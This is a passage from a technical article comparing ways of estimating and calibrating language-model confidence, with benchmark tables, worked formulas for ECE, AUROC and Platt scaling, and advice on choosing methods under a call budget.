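| Full distribution, five samples | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.844 | 0.060 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.692 | 0.166 |
| Rephrasing (SPUQ) | 0.776 | 0.145 | – | – |
| DINCO, text only | 0.817 | 0.127 | – | – |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.765 | 0.099 |
| Arguing for each option (T3) | – | – | 0.858 | 0.134 |
| Replacing the chosen option | – | – | 0.856 | 0.120 |

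A "full distribution" divides 100% among several candidates and, on open-ended questions, "none of the above".

### What the benchmark found

Comparing candidate answers helps even within a single response. Asking for a full distribution instead of one confidence raised AUROC on open-ended questions from 0.722 to 0.771 and lowered ECE from 0.235 to 0.141. The difference was largest on hard questions. On HotpotQA, where Qwen3-4B got only about a quarter of the questions right, its ECE fell from 0.643 to 0.198. Wang and Zhang suggest that a "none of the above" option helps here because the model can assign its remaining probability to it.

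Repeating the prompt five times helped more than changing it. The program groups the five responses by meaning, averages the confidences for each group, and returns the answer with the highest average. A response with a different answer probably counts as zero, since the paper reports that disagreement lowers the average, but the paper doesn't specify this. With one stated confidence per response, average accuracy also rose from 69.7% to 70.5%.

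Methods that used samples without stated confidences did less well. The best of these 11 methods, SelfCheckGPT, had an AUROC of 0.783. It uses an entailment model to check how strongly the samples contradict the main answer. The other ways of comparing samples were all within three points of this, so adding stated confidences mattered more than the choice of comparison formula.

Combining signals usually works well, but not always. SteerConf and DINCO combine agreement with stated confidence, and both did well at ranking open-ended answers. BSDetector also combines the two, with a weight of 0.7 on agreement and 0.3 on the model's verdict of "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". Its AUROC was 0.776, no better than using samples alone. The verdict probably adds little if the model nearly always chooses "correct".

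More elaborate methods were often worse. One method compares the individual steps in several chains of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.698 on open-ended questions and 0.502 on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. This comparison can mislead because two sound arguments for the same answer can use different steps. Another method uses ten copies of the model, which answer each question and then discuss it. Its AUROC was 0.787 on open-ended questions. Wang and Zhang think the discussion may have led copies in the minority to switch from correct answers to the majority's answer.

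T3 and replacing the chosen option, the two methods designed for multiple-choice questions, had the best AUROC on them. But five full distributions came within 0.014 of T3's AUROC and had less than half its ECE. T3 also lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy to 66.0%, from 78.0% with a single ordinary answer.

No method was best for every model. SteerConf ranked answers best for the Qwen models, five full distributions did best for DeepSeek-V3.2, and five responses with two guesses each did best for GPT-5-mini. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, and its single stated confidence had an ECE of 0.010. Averaging five samples raised the ECE to 0.108, because any disagreement lowered a confidence that was already about right. SteerConf raised it to 0.440 while 96.4% of the answers were right, so its average confidence must have been only about 0.52. The prompt that asks for very low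 confidence seems to have lowered GPT-5-mini's confidence too much.

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT don't produce probabilities, so Wang and Zhang converted the methods' scores to probabilities with a mapping tuned on 50 labelled answers. Semantic entropy still had an ECE of 0.326 for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, which suggests that the mapping was too simple. AUROC is therefore the fairer comparison. The AUROCs for GPT-5-mini on CoQA depend on only about 25 wrong answers out of 500, so small differences between them mean little.

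SteerConf's reported accuracy is also doubtful. The paper gives an average of 71.6% on open-ended questions, the highest of any method, but the 12 individual results average 69.0%, slightly below the 69.6% for ordinary answers.

### A confidence that ignores the answer

A method can do well on both ECE and AUROC without using the answer. Xia and colleagues show this with a simulation of 100,000 questions, each with ten answers. Each question has a random difficulty $d$ between 0 and 1, and each answer to it is correct with probability $p = 1 - d$. One simulated estimator is given the difficulty and assigns a confidence of $p$ to every answer to the question, right or wrong.

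This estimator had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. The last two values follow from the set-up. The expected Brier score is the average of $p(1-p)$, which is $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. For AUROC, easy questions supply more of the correct answers, so the confidences of correct answers have density $2p$. A random wrong answer has a confidence below $p$ with probability $2p - p^2$. The chance that the correct answer has the higher confidence is therefore

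$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

Xia and colleagues propose three more measures to detect this sort of problem:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence when the instructions change but the answer keeps its meaning.
- Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across differently worded answers with the same meaning.
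- Sensitivity measures how much the confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes.

To compute sensitivity, they sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. If $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average difference in confidence between answers in the largest group and answers in the smallest, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average difference within the largest group, the sensitivity for that question is

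$$|D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}|.$$

The question-only estimator has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

They then tested ten methods on 11 models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. The table gives average results for five of the methods on trivia. The question-only classifier uses the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model has written an answer.

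| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Answer probability, rescaled | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| P(True) | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Question-only classifier | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

High robustness and stability aren't very impressive here, because a model that states 95% for everything would score 1 on both, and stated confidence comes close to doing that. Averaged over the four question sets, the robustness of stated confidence was 0.986 when only the instructions for answering changed and 0.913 when the request for a confidence changed, for example from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 10 or to a list of phrases.

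Sensitivity is the more useful measure, but it doesn't check whether confidence changes in the right direction. For the question of which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters stated a confidence of 1 in "Convex" and 0 in both "Concave" and "Concave lens". Its sensitivity and stability on this question were both a perfect 1, although the right answer is concave. Across many questions, the direction does seem better than random for P(True). Its average sensitivity was 0.347 when only one of the two compared answers was right, and 0.231 when both were right or both wrong.

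Xia and colleagues left out agreement-based methods because the new measures already require several sampled answers. If seven of ten samples are "Paris" and three are "Lyon", self-consistency gives every "Paris" answer a confidence of 0.7 and every "Lyon" answer 0.3. Its stability is 1 by construction, and its sensitivity is the difference between the two shares, 0.4. If the samples split evenly, both cities get 0.5 and the sensitivity is 0. These values only reflect how the samples divided, so they don't test how the method responds to a new answer.

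### When ranking is enough

Suppose a company has 1,000 answers and its staff have time to check 100. They should check the 100 with the lowest confidence, so only the ranking matters. Ties are a bigger problem than overconfidence, because if 600 answers share the lowest confidence, the staff can't use the ranking to choose which of them to check.

Despite its sensitivity of 0, a question-only estimator could do this job fairly well because it identifies the hard questions. It would be useless, however, for choosing the best of several answers to one question. Xia and colleagues recommend stability and sensitivity for that use, and robustness for public question-answering systems whose prompts change over time. They consider ordinary calibration measures sufficient when the prompt is fixed and the answers vary little.

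The number itself matters when someone has to weigh costs. If a wrong answer costs $L$ and a check that always finds the error costs $r$, checking an answer with confidence $c$ is worthwhile when $(1-c)L > r$, or

$$c < 1 - \frac{r}{L}.$$

If a wrong answer costs \$50 and a check costs \$5, the company should check every answer with a confidence below 0.9. But if the model gives 0.95 to answers that are right only 80% of the time, the company won't check them and will lose an average of \$10 on each instead of paying \$5. Underconfidence also wastes money. With SteerConf's confidences for GPT-5-mini on CoQA, the company would pay \$5 each to check many answers whose expected loss was only about \$1.80.

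### Fitting a curve on labelled answers

Rescaling can correct such numbers, and it works on prompt-based confidences as well as token probabilities. Platt scaling is a common choice, and it produced the rescaled row in the table above. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b)}}, \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

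The fitted number $a$ stretches or shrinks the confidences, as temperature scaling does, and $b$ shifts them all up or down. For example, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, a stated confidence of 0.9 becomes about 0.52.

The shift matters for models that are usually wrong. Suppose a model states 0.8 for every answer and is right 20% of the time. Temperature scaling can bring 0.8 down toward 0.5 but never below it, so ECE stays at 0.30 or more. Platt scaling can bring it down to 0.2. Zhao and colleagues got results much like this when they fitted four methods to stated confidences on half of their data and computed ECE on the other half:

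| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, search questions | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, search questions | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, made ECE worse on MMLU. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning had ECEs within about 0.03 of each other, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

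Platt scaling doesn't make confidences better at identifying wrong answers, because the order of the answers stays the same as long as $a$ is positive. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, $a$ was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task, so rescaling couldn't change which answers would be checked first. Isotonic regression can lose some of the ranking, because it gives every confidence on the same step the same value.

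In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Platt scaling often reduced the paper's version of calibration error from above 0.400 to below 0.030. It also narrowed the confidences to a small range near the average accuracy. Xia and colleagues saw something similar on trivia, where rescaling cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.05 and left AUROC at 0.70. This isn't necessarily a fault of the rescaling, because accurate confidences have to be close together if the original scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

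A small labelled set is enough to start with. On mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) substantially improved the calibration of the answer's average token probability with 50 labelled examples. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested a model that makes decisions in fixed formats, such as choosing an option or giving a score. It grouped the decisions by format and number of options and fitted a separate curve to each group. Temperature scaling reached an average ECE of 0.089 with 10 labelled items per group and improved only to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling was better from 40 items onward and reached 0.046 with 320. To reduce the error to 65% of its original value, temperature scaling needed 10 items per group, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80.

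The more flexible methods need more data because each part of their curve depends on fewer answers. With 300 labelled answers and 80% accuracy, the standard error of the overall accuracy is about 0.02. In a bin with 30 of those answers, it is about 0.07.

With more labels, one can train a separate model to predict whether an answer is right. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz De Araujo and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 models and four styles of prompt, and reported better calibration than with token probabilities or stated confidence. Such a model takes compute to train and run, whereas applying a fitted curve takes almost none.

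### Why the curve has to be refitted

A fitted curve maps each confidence to how often answers at that confidence were right on one labelled set of questions, so it may not suit another set. Suppose answers at 0.9 were right 60% of the time in the labelled set, so the curve maps 0.9 to 0.6. If answers at 0.9 are right 85% of the time on easier questions, the curve will make them underconfident by 0.25. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, for example, a fitted temperature transferred poorly between datasets.

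In *SCOPE*, a model compares pairs of answers and declines when its confidence falls below a threshold meant to keep errors at 10%. When the threshold was fitted on an easy benchmark, errors on harder ones rose to as much as 20%. Thresholds fitted on the harder benchmarks gave error rates of only 3.5% to 6.7% on the easy one, so the model declined more often than it needed to.

The loss can be much greater. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied thresholds fitted on MMLU to ARC, a set of science questions. One model then answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% using a threshold fitted on ARC, and two others answered none. Refitting with 25 labelled answers couldn't fix this, because the method requires 95% certainty that the error rate is below 10%. Even 25 correct answers out of 25 would not be enough,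 since a system with a 10% error rate would achieve that with probability $0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$. It takes at least 29 answers, all correct, to bring that probability below 0.05.

Calibration fitted on one task sometimes works on a similar one. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) fitted thresholds on one set of long factual texts and found that they kept the error rate close to the target on another set, though less accurately than on the original.

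Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the questions. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the same answers had much lower token probabilities after a bare question than after the full prompt, so no single calibration curve could have been right for both. A new model needs a new curve for the same reason.

If new labels aren't available, agreement between a model's answers can partly replace them. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses whether the answers agree to calibrate confidence. When the language of the mathematics questions changed after fitting, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for uncorrected token probabilities. But when the type of mathematics problem changed, a version that mapped token probability to agreement did worse than the uncorrected probabilities. Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that the model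 repeats every time, so even a small labelled sample is a valuable check.

### The trade-offs side by side

The call counts in this table include the call that produces the answer. "Text" means black-box access, and "probabilities" means access to token probabilities.

| Method | Calls per answer | Access | Labelled data | Effect on accuracy | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 1 | Probabilities | None | None | Depends heavily on the prompt; near 1 after reasoning |
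| Adding answer wordings | 1, plus scoring about five wordings per candidate | Probabilities | None | Small loss in most tests | Little gain when candidates overlap |
| Correcting label bias | 1, plus up to three per prompt | Probabilities | None | Usually a gain | Harmful when one label really is more common |
| Rotating the options | One per option | Probabilities; text gives only votes | None | Usually a gain | Overconfidence remains |
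| Adding retrieved text | 1, plus a search | Text | None | Large gain or loss | High confidence in answers from bad passages |
| P(True) | 2 | Probabilities | Solved examples help | None | High values for several competing answers |
| Stated confidence | 1 | Text | None | Very small | Most values near the top of the scale |
| Full distribution | 1 | Text | None | Small on factual questions | Guesses before reasoning hurt on maths |
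| Self-consistency | 5 to 20 | Text | None | Often a small gain | The same mistake in every sample |
| Rephrasing | 5 to 10, plus writing | Text | None | None if the original answer is kept; otherwise often a loss | Rewrites that change the question |
| SteerConf | 5 | Text | None | Gain or loss | Very low confidence in good answers |
| DINCO | About 10, plus ratings | Best with probabilities | None | Small | Equal ratings for every candidate |
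| Rescaling | No extra calls | Any confidence | About 50 to a few hundred answers | None | Out of date after a change of prompt, model or questions |

Calls also differ in price. A sampled answer with reasoning may take 1,000 tokens, while a P(True) rating takes one, so five ratings can cost much less than five more samples on problems that need long reasoning.

### Choosing with a budget of ten calls

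Suppose someone needs confidences for short factual answers and can make ten calls per question. If they have labelled answers, Platt scaling can remove most of the calibration error without extra calls, so the ten calls are better used to improve discrimination.

If the model returns only text, a good starting point is to ask for a full distribution several times and average the results. In the 2026 benchmark, five such responses had the best average ECE on both kinds of question and nearly the best AUROC. To see how it works with ten calls, suppose six responses to a question about an actor's birth year give 1980 a probability of 0.6, 1990 a probability of 0.2, and "none of the above" 0.2. The other four give 1980 a probability of 0.3, 1990 a probability of 0.5, and "none of the above" 0.2. The average for 1980 is

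$$\frac{6 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.3}{10} = 0.48.$$

Self-consistency would give 1980 a confidence of 0.6, because it ignores the doubt within each response.

Fewer than ten calls may be enough. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With only two samples, combining stated confidence with self-consistency raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average. This was better than either signal alone with many more samples, and further samples added less and less. One could therefore start with two to five calls and make the rest only for questions on which the responses disagree or the confidence is close to the decision threshold.

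The combination worked best in mathematics, where the model should finish its reasoning before it lists any guesses.

If token probabilities are available, it's worth testing a single-call measure before using ten calls. One can take the probability of a direct answer, rescale it on about 200 labelled questions, and compute its AUROC on another 200. If the AUROC is high enough, the other nine calls are unnecessary. Otherwise, DINCO with five samples and five distractors is a strong candidate, since it beat ten ordinary samples. Wang and Zhang tested only a simplified text version of DINCO, so it's unclear whether the full version would beat ten averaged distributions.

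DINCO and the averaged distributions can be used without labelled answers, but you then can't know how far off their confidence scores are. In that case it is safer to use the scores to rank answers, for example to check the 10% with the lowest scores.

For a multiple-choice question with four options, the ten calls can also use different orders of the options. Eight calls would cover each of the four rotations twice, and averaging the full distributions from these calls would reduce position bias. The benchmark didn't test this combination, but it is easy to compare with ordinary sampling in one order on labelled questions, because both use the same number of calls.
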